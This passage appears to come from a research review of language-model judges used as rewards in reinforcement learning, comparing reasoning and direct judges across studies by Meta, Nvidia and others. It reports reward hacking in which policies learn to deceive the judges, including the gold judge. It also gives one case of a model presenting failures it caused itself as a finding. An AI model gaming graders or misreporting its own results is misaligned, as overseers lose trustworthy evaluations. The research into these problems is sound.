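Label noise explains only part of the gap. Suppose that there is a true ranking and that each researcher independently picks the better proposal of a pair with the same probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A judge that always picked the better proposal would score about 87% against the labels. A judge that scores 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with about 87% for the researchers.

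However, the assumption of a true ranking is doubtful. When Baig and colleagues analyzed the discussions, they traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, which is ordinary noise. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems will behave or how well a technique will generalize, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

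The way the proposals were made may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts, and the researchers saw only those that survived several rounds of best-of-N selection. If a model has removed the proposals that look weak to a model, the remaining differences are likely to be hard for models to detect. A developer would have the same problem if they used a judge to select among a strong policy's answers and then a similar judge to evaluate the selected answers.

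Baig and colleagues found two faults. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

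Models do much better at a related task in which experiments supply feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a judge reading a proposal has to predict whether the idea is bad, whereas a model designing experiments can find out from the results.

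### Judges that favor their own work

If the best available model is also the best judge, developers will be tempted to let it judge itself. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so even the best models' work still needs a judge that can find its faults.

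One case from that round shows how a model can misjudge its own results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own token limit had caused them. If asked to check its report, the same model might well have made the same mistake again.

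A judge may also favor its own work, and greater ability doesn't seem to prevent this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more advanced models are no less biased toward their own work, and can be more biased. Using a judge from a different model family may help. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lu and colleagues that found judging across families particularly effective.

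A judge's self-preference directly distorts comparisons between models. In GRPO, however, a fixed bonus for the judge's own style cancels out because all the answers in a group come from the same policy. The bonus does harm if it varies between answers, for example if the judge gives more credit to answers that repeat its own misconceptions. The policy would then learn to repeat those misconceptions more often.

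A strong policy can also become good at pleasing judges in general. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's observation rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect from a policy trained for a long time against unchanging judges.

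### Renewing the judge

A developer can instead retrain the judge whenever the policy improves. This requires correct labels for the new policy's answers, which are the hardest for the old judge to grade. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs. A program can't check an ordinary written proof against an answer key, and few people can grade a difficult one.

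DeepSeek's verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The policy trains on these scores and learns to write better proofs. DeepSeek then labels some of the new, harder proofs, trains the verifier on them and repeats the cycle.

To label a proof, DeepSeek has the verifier read it many times. Whenever the verifier reports a fault, further model calls check whether the fault is real, a step called meta-verification. The proof gets a low score if enough readings turn up confirmed faults, and full marks if none do. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels altogether.

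This is different from taking a vote. Suppose that a single reading finds the flaw in a subtle proof with probability 0.17, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B caught Qwen3-32B's errors. A majority of 32 readings would then almost always approve the proof. But if the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is

1 − 0.83³² = 0.997

Searching for a single objection also flags good proofs, because verifiers sometimes report faults that don't exist. If each reading of a good proof has a 0.1 probability of reporting such a fault, 97% of good proofs will receive at least one objection in 32 readings. Checking the objections makes the search usable. Suppose the check confirms 90% of real faults and 5% of imaginary ones, and a proof fails once two objections are confirmed. Then 97% of the flawed proofs fail, and only 1% of the good ones.

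The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how many readings plus a check can judge much better than a single reading, while using too much compute to run at every step of training. Training the verifier on the resulting labels teaches it to find in one reading mistakes that previously took dozens. It can then score the stronger policy with little compute, until the policy's remaining mistakes again become too subtle for it to catch.

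The procedure works only on flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of gap, proofs with that gap will get full marks, and training will reinforce the error. Rewarding a policy with that verifier then encourages it to produce more such gaps. The occasional human label is therefore most useful on proofs that the verifier approves on every reading, even though these seem to need it least.

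DeepSeek reports strong results in competition mathematics, so the cycle can work there. It would be harder to set up for research proposals. A second reader can check a claim that line 12 of a proof doesn't follow from line 11, but has nothing as definite to check in a claim that a research question is unimportant. When the researchers in *TASTE* disagreed about such matters, they often hadn't missed anything that a further check could have revealed.

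## Meta's test of reasoning judges as the reward in training

Most comparisons of reasoning and direct judges use answers that no policy has learned to write for that judge. In reinforcement learning the answers change in response to the scores, so an error that affects few answers at the start can affect most of them by the end. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of judge under these conditions. (This group, at Meta and Yale, is not the one that built DeepSeek-GRM.)

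### The gold judge and its pupils

The test follows the design Gao and colleagues used in 2022, which treats a strong model's judgments as correct. Here the gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its weights are open and its reasoning is readable, so smaller judges can learn from its reasoning as well as its scores.

The gold judge gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and score together. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

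1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. Predicting 5 when the gold judge gave 7 earns 0.95, and an unusable output earns −1. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. It cut the share of malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and was trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals during training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

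The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that puts 60% on 8, 30% on 7 and 10% on 9 gives a reward of 7.8. The averaging separates answers that would otherwise tie at 8, and GRPO needs such differences in reward.

### Direct judges of every size

Most policies trained with direct judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end, including those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

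Liu and colleagues also penalized the Llama policy for moving away from its starting point. They tested four penalty strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policy hacked the judge at all four. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that such a penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score.

GRPO itself may make matters worse near the top of the scale because it rescales scores within each group. Scores of 8.99, 8.98, 8.98 and 8.97 produce the same adjusted rewards as 8, 6, 6 and 4, so a policy that already receives nearly the maximum keeps changing in whatever direction raises its score by another hundredth of a point.

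A smaller experiment supports the finding about size with a better standard than a gold judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies on grade-school mathematics, where the correct answers are known but the judge doesn't see them. The judges were direct, and their reward came from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters:

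| Qwen2.5 judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge stayed reliable longest, but it eventually accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Training with it neither harmed the policy nor measurably improved it. The judge may not be the reason for the lack of improvement, because rewarding correct answers directly produced no detectable gain for this policy either. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers, but training with a judge never clearly improved it.

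### The gold judge's verdict on reasoning judges

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also eventually gave their policies almost the maximum score. But this time the gold judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Size still mattered, since policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge got worse as training went on. However, they reached a higher peak and then declined less than policies trained with a direct judge of the same size.

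Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairwise judges, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and the Llama policy. The direct version agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning version on 94.8%. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the other seven. As before, training with the direct judge led to reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge led to a high score from the gold judge.

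Taken at face value, this means a small reasoning judge gives better rewards than a non-reasoning judge more than three times its size. However, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) later found that direct judges trained the better policy.

### Agreement with the gold judge is a poor guide

Static tests would not have predicted these results. After training, direct and reasoning judges differed little in how well they agreed with the gold judge on 738 held-out answers. Liu and colleagues measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and, on the scale used here, 100 for perfect agreement. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

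| Training judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B direct | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| 14B direct, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Hacking |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Hacking |
| 8B reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Hacking, worse than at medium effort |
| 8B reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
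| 4B reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 8B reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |

A direct judge has the highest agreement in the table. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received these rubrics both during its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3 model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, they added only 1.9 points, and the policies still hacked the judge.

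The two judges trained by reinforcement learning alone allow an even closer comparison. They wrote out their reasoning and learned from the gold judge's scores, but never saw its reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold judge as often as the 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning (86.0 against 85.9). Yet training with the 8-billion-parameter judge led to hacking, while training with the 4-billion-parameter judge led to rising gold scores. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Policies trained with an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B reasoning judge also quickly earned higher scores from that judge but improved only to a limited extent on the gold judge's scores.

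To test the effect of reasoning effort, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge the training data again with low and medium effort, and trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate the results. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium-effort judge 200, and the high-effort judge 982. Agreement rose with effort, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and so did the policies' gold scores. The policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training scores sooner and showed worse reward hacking.

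This is among the more direct evidence that longer reasoning makes a judge more useful in training, but reasoning length wasn't the only difference between the judges. To keep the labels consistent, the group dropped every example that the gold judge scored differently with shorter reasoning than with long reasoning. This left the low-effort judge with 125,000 examples, compared with about 165,000 for the other two, and probably removed many of the harder ones. The gold judge also graded the final policies at high effort, so only the high-effort judge had learned to imitate the kind of reasoning used in the final grading.

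### When the standard itself fails

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly because their answers deceived the gold judge. These answers also deceived GPT-4.1 acting as the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard.

The benchmark scores show how large the error can be. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the Llama policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8%, just below the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. On the hard prompts, it scored 86.2%, against o3's 86.8%. The policy trained with the pointwise 4-billion-parameter judge scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. The Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark.

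The rising gold scores therefore aren't evidence of better answers. Some of the early rise may be real improvement, but the scores alone don't separate it from the deception. This is the known weakness of the gold-judge design, which can't detect errors that both judges make.

Learning from the gold judge's reasoning could make such shared errors more likely. A judge trained only on the scores will tend to make different errors from the gold judge, so the gold judge can detect when a policy exploits them. A judge trained to imitate the reasoning may also reproduce the gold judge's errors. On this reading, the policies hacked the judge in both cases, but the gold judge could detect it only when the judge had been trained on scores alone. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The failure of the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge suggests that imitation alone isn't sufficient,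 perhaps because such a small model imitates badly.

The results on reasoning effort are ambiguous for the same reason. Longer reasoning brought the training judge's scores closer to the gold judge's, and policies trained with it scored higher with the gold judge. Those higher scores don't show whether a careful human reader would also have preferred the policies' responses.

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, failed to catch answers crafted to get a high score, even though its prompt told it to check for them. Liu and colleagues revised the prompt several more times after seeing the outputs, but the judge still missed them. The Llama policy that exploited this weakness has only 8 billion parameters, and its training never used the gold judge's scores on the policy's answers.

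Both deceived judges come from OpenAI, so judges from other developers might have done better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) graded policies with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. When the training judge marked criteria as newly satisfied, they counted how many of these the whole panel rejected.

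| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

gpt-oss-120b, which served as Meta's gold judge, is thus a much better training judge than the weaker GPT-4o-mini, but a good part of the new credit it gives is still undeserved. The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

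A panel also has limits. Strong judges preferred the trained policy when they worked from the criteria, but preferred the policy from before training when they judged overall quality without the criteria. After training, the policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the same reservation about its own measure of hacking, which uses one stronger judge from another model family.

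Checking outputs against known answers avoids this problem, as in RRM's training experiment, but open-ended writing has no answer key, so somebody has to read what the policy writes. The Meta team inspected about 100 examples, and the pattern was consistent enough that far fewer would have revealed it.

### The cost of a judge inside the training loop

A reasoning judge has to assess every answer before the policy can learn from it. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the policy, and another four to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 3,800 GPU-hours for judging alone. Based on the times they report, training a reasoning judge took about 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, so using the judge to train one policy took two and a half to five times as much compute as training the judge. The compute required is also why their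 reasoning judges stop at 8 billion parameters, while the direct ones go up to 14 billion.

Pairwise judging takes far more compute because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. On the same hardware, training took about six times as long. A full run of 1,200 steps would have taken about a month, and the researchers did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

### How Nvidia uses fewer comparisons

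In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia describes training a policy with a pairwise judge on 16 answers per prompt. Judging every pair would take 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16. Each answer appears once in the first position and once in the second, which also reduces position bias.

The saving matters because the judge is much larger than the policy. The judge is a Qwen3 reasoning model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, while the policy uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. If a comparison is as long as an answer, comparing the answers in a circle takes about seven times as much computation as writing them, and comparing all pairs would take about 55 times as much as writing them.

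With so few comparisons, simply naming the winner would give the policy little to learn from. An answer could win twice, once or not at all, and if the order is random and the judge consistent, about a third of the answers would fall into each group. A mediocre answer between two bad ones would get the top reward. Nvidia's judge therefore also scores both answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the two helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking separates them:

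first score + (3.5 − ranking), second score + (ranking − 3.5)

If two answers both score 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. Each answer's reward is its average score over its two comparisons.

Nvidia trained this judge with GRPO on data that includes human preferences, penalizing it for the distance between its scores and the labels:

reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − error in first score − error in second score − error in ranking

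Training on graded scores teaches the judge how much better an answer is, which a reward for the right winner alone does not.

Another way to use fewer comparisons is to compare all the other answers with a single one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks this answer at random from the group and makes each comparison in both orders. By October 2026, Nvidia had also stopped comparing answers in a circle. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge compares every answer with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B.

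| Method | Judgments for 8 answers | Judgments for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Circle | 8 | 16 |
| One opponent from the group, both orders | 14 | 30 |
| Fixed opponent from another model, one order | 8 | 16 |

When every answer is compared with the same opponent, no answer gains an advantage from being paired with a weaker one. But once the policy improves enough that every answer beats this opponent, wins and losses no longer distinguish the answers, and the reward depends entirely on the graded scores.

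Nvidia's reports don't measure how much these shortcuts reduce accuracy, and its teams have made different choices. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same Qwen3 judge but compares all pairs, to keep the quality of the training signal high.

Using fewer comparisons makes a large judge practical to run, but no harder to exploit. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports that policies exploit weaknesses in the reward model more as they become larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable than they are. Reasoning helped, but substantial failures remained. Nvidia responded by training a new judge on more data, starting from an early version of Ultra. The judge can follow written principles, a feature introduced in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). After each round of training, the developers look for weaknesses in the policy and address them by changing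 the data and principles, without retraining the judge.

For the October models, Nvidia trained a version of the Ultra judge with a penalty on the length of its reasoning, because shorter judgments make policy training substantially faster. Meta's low-effort judge was easier to hack than its medium-effort one, so the penalty may make Nvidia's judge easier to hack too. Nvidia evaluates the resulting policies on an internal chat benchmark and publishes no comparison with the longer-reasoning judge.

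## Judge size and policy size varied together: the scaling study of October 2026

Meta's policies all had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so its experiment could not show how policy size affects the choice of judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov varied the size of both the judge and the policy. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used them to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. Direct judges usually trained the better policy, the opposite of Meta's result.

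### From Reddit votes to a trained policy

The experiment uses three sets of preferences and one frozen model, each with a different role.

The first set comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and treats the one with more reader votes as better. It includes a pair only if each story has at least 10 votes, the gap between them is clear, and the winner was posted later, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. Raychev and colleagues trained the gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 of these pairs. It gives a verdict without reasoning, so it takes little compute to run, and its verdicts match the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

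The gold judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the training judges learned from those labels. Direct judges learned to output the verdict through ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning judges had no reasoning to imitate, since the gold judge writes none. They trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the right verdict.

Raychev and colleagues also gave the reasoning judges a bonus for being right in both orders, but it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every right verdict in a group, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the doubling.

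The training judge produces the third set of preferences during policy training, which uses online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the pair is dropped if the two verdicts cancel out. A run of 460 steps uses about 88,000 prompts.

The frozen model is the copy of the starting policy that the DPO loss uses for comparison.

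### How the ratings work

Every 10 steps, the policy writes stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compares stories from different runs and stages of training, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into Elo ratings. If two policies have ratings R(A) and R(B), then

P(A's story beats B's) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means winning 85%. Ratings from the training judges' verdicts are on a different scale from the gold judge's, so the important comparison is whether the two ratings move in different directions. A policy with 1,900 points from its training judge and 900 from the gold judge is not necessarily overrated by 1,000 points.

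### More accurate judges, worse policies

On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size. Training made a large difference, raising the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%. Taking 5 or 16 votes raised agreement only slightly, so Raychev and colleagues used one judgment per order when training policies.

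Fein and colleagues had found that reasoning lowered judges' accuracy on these stories from 78% to 72%. They had trained their reasoning judges to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, it reached only 64.7% accuracy, so the training method probably explains the difference.

The ranking usually reversed when the judges trained policies. In this table, a positive number means the direct judge's policy had the higher gold rating.

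| Policy | Judge | Lead at the peak (95% interval) | Lead averaged over the five best snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 |

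Direct judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for the lead at peak performance is entirely above zero. The average lead at the peak is 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

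When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was used to train a policy of the same size, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to about 500 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This contrasts with what Lile and Rafailov's 2024 work with Mahan and colleagues had suggested. Reasoning judges did better on unfamiliar test sets in that work, which suggested that they would also perform better as a policy's stories became less like human ones.

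The ratings are noisy, however. In a run with an untrained reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a change as large as the average lead in the table. Picking each run's peak favors snapshots that rated high by chance. The averages over five snapshots are more reliable, and they show the same pattern. But each setting has only one training run of each kind, and the intervals reflect uncertainty in the comparisons, not how much a second run might differ.

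### Why accuracy is a poor guide here

Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy, so that they could vary accuracy without changing the type of judge. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy. Neither size nor format can explain this, because both versions had the same size and format. The ratings are noisy, though, so this reversal could be chance.

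The DPO loss shows how a more accurate judge could do more harm. Let Δ be how much more the policy favors the better story over the worse one than the frozen model does, measured in log-probability. A correct label pushes Δ up with weight β × σ(−βΔ), while a wrong label pushes it down with weight β × σ(βΔ). Since σ(−βΔ) and σ(βΔ) add up to 1, replacing a correct label with a wrong one changes the update by

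β × (gradient of Δ)

The harm from an error therefore depends on how strongly the misjudged pair of stories moves the policy, and in which direction. Errors that all favor the same kind of story add up, while scattered errors partly cancel. Static accuracy weights every error equally and is measured on human-written stories rather than the policy's own.

The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because pairs with contradictory verdicts are dropped. Raychev and colleagues did not measure either effect, so these are possible explanations for their result.

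Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge that scores answers can rank them all correctly and still train a policy slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores, so it doubles when the variance falls by a factor of eight. The variance depends on what the policy tends to write, so a judge that suits one policy can be a poor choice for another. The result doesn't apply directly to online DPO, where the judge picks a winner and the size of its preference has no effect.

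### Judges larger than the policy

For the 4-billion-parameter policy, making the judge larger than the policy still helped.

| Judge | Peak gold rating, direct judge | Peak gold rating, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,488 | about 1,350 |
| 8B | 1,549 | 1,507 |
| 14B | 1,719 | 1,451 |

The policy trained with the largest direct judge would beat the one trained with the 4-billion-parameter direct judge in about 79% of comparisons. With reasoning judges, the policy stops improving once the judge reaches 8 billion parameters, although the difference between the two largest judge sizes is small compared with the noise.

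Raychev and colleagues summarized the results by fitting a straight line to the average of each run's five best ratings, using the logarithms of both sizes. These are the gains per doubling:

| | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 176 points | 136 points |
| Reasoning judge | 119 points | 116 points |

The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it has three coefficients for each kind of judge, fitted to only eight settings. It may also miss a slowdown in gains as judges get larger. Between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter direct judges, the five-snapshot average rises from 1,467 to 1,630, about 90 points per doubling, well below the fitted 136.

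The study varied the judge's size only with the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, and the policy's size only with the judge fixed at 4 billion. No run paired the 8-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge, for example. The fit assumes that doubling the judge's size helps every policy equally, and the data can't test this.

One comparison is relevant to dividing parameters between the policy and the judge. With direct judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,645 over the five best snapshots, while a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,513. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, averaging 1,488 against 1,402. The larger policy also takes more compute after training, since a developer runs the judge only during training but runs the policy every time someone uses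 it.

Earlier experiments also support larger judges, but the benefit depends on the task. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using scalar reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best style-adjusted Arena-Hard results and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, but made almost no difference to code. Training with the smallest was unstable and mostly made answers longer. Extending its stable training from 350 to 950 steps took several extra techniques, none of which the largest model needed.

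In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model did better on reasoning tasks than policies trained with a 9-billion-parameter one, but worse on AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers. The paper suggests that the larger reward model may have overfitted to noise in the human preferences.

A judge's task can matter more than its size. *ACE-RL* (2025) trained policies on long-form writing and tested them on WritingBench. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score from 59.6 to 61.3. Having the smaller judge check specific constraints instead of giving an overall rating raised the score to 71.3. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the larger judge added 1.5 points and constraint checking added 3.6.

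### Larger policies peaked sooner

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320. The two smaller policies were still close to their best at the end, around step 460. A larger policy may find the judge's weaknesses sooner. Larger judges seem to delay the decline in gold rating, since the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 460 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and at step 440 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

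Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected when the gold score peaked, but they located the peak by how far the policy had moved from its starting point rather than by the number of steps. Both results could be right if larger policies move faster. The October study can't settle this because its surviving records of how far each policy moved are smoothed and incomplete.

The best runs with direct judges peaked between steps 420 and 460, just before training ended. We don't know whether longer training would have improved those policies further or made them collapse, as Meta's did within 1,200 steps.

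A separate experiment suggests that the direct judges could have supported more training. Raychev and colleagues varied β, the constant that controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to its starting version. The loosest setting they tried, 0.002, gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 at 0.1. Their main runs used 0.02.

### How much the gold ratings can tell us

The direct judges were trained by fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain the difference between them.

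The gold judge also resembles one side of the comparison, the direct training judges. All of them are direct judges from the Qwen3 family, trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences when scoring stories unlike those in their training data. The gold judge and the direct training judges might then share preferences unrelated to quality. Raychev and colleagues propose testing this by comparing the gold judge with the model it was trained from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in policy training.

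To check the result, a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared 80 pairs of stories by 4-billion-parameter policies. Half the pairs came from runs with 4-billion-parameter judges and half from runs with 14-billion-parameter judges. The direct judges' policies won 42 pairs and the reasoning judges' policies won 38.

Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, but it is less favorable to their result than that suggests. Based on the gold ratings, the direct judges' policies should have won about 68% of the first group and 82% of the second, or 60 of the 80 pairs. They won 42, and the 95% interval for their win rate is 42% to 63%, well below the predicted 75%. The second judge used different criteria and saw each pair only once, but the policies' large advantage under the gold judge evidently doesn't hold for every judge.

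The stories themselves are another reason for caution. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a direct judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line. The equivalent policy trained by a reasoning judge repeated fewer lines in its stories. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others open the same way, so it doesn't penalize this repetition.

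We also don't know how well the gold judge reflects what people think of machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues tested this for an 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the same kind of votes. For each of 40 prompts, the model scored 64 stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Human readers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41% of the time. The difference is modest for stories at opposite ends of the model's ranking, and neither GPT model had been trained against the scalar model.

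### Why Meta found the opposite

The experiment that Liu and colleagues ran at Meta differs from the October study in several ways.

| | Meta | October study |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Qwen3-32B, trained on votes, direct |
| Training of the reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Training of the policies | GRPO | Online DPO |
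| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Judge with the better policies | Reasoning | Direct |

Judging format and judge size probably don't explain the reversal. Meta's main judges scored answers separately, while the October judges compared pairs, but Meta got the same ranking when it tried pairwise judges. Both studies used Qwen3 judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

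The task, the training algorithm and the length of training could all matter. In Meta's runs, the gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose fastest late in training, after more steps than the October runs had. But steps in GRPO and online DPO aren't equivalent, so we can't compare the two timelines step for step. Raychev and colleagues also trained policies on general instructions, but they used untrained judges and a different gold judge, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

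How the reasoning judges were trained may reconcile these findings. Like the Meta reasoning judges that policies hacked, the October judges learned by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of the gold judge's reasoning to imitate. Perhaps policies trained with a reasoning judge earn high gold scores only if that judge has learned to reason as the gold judge does.

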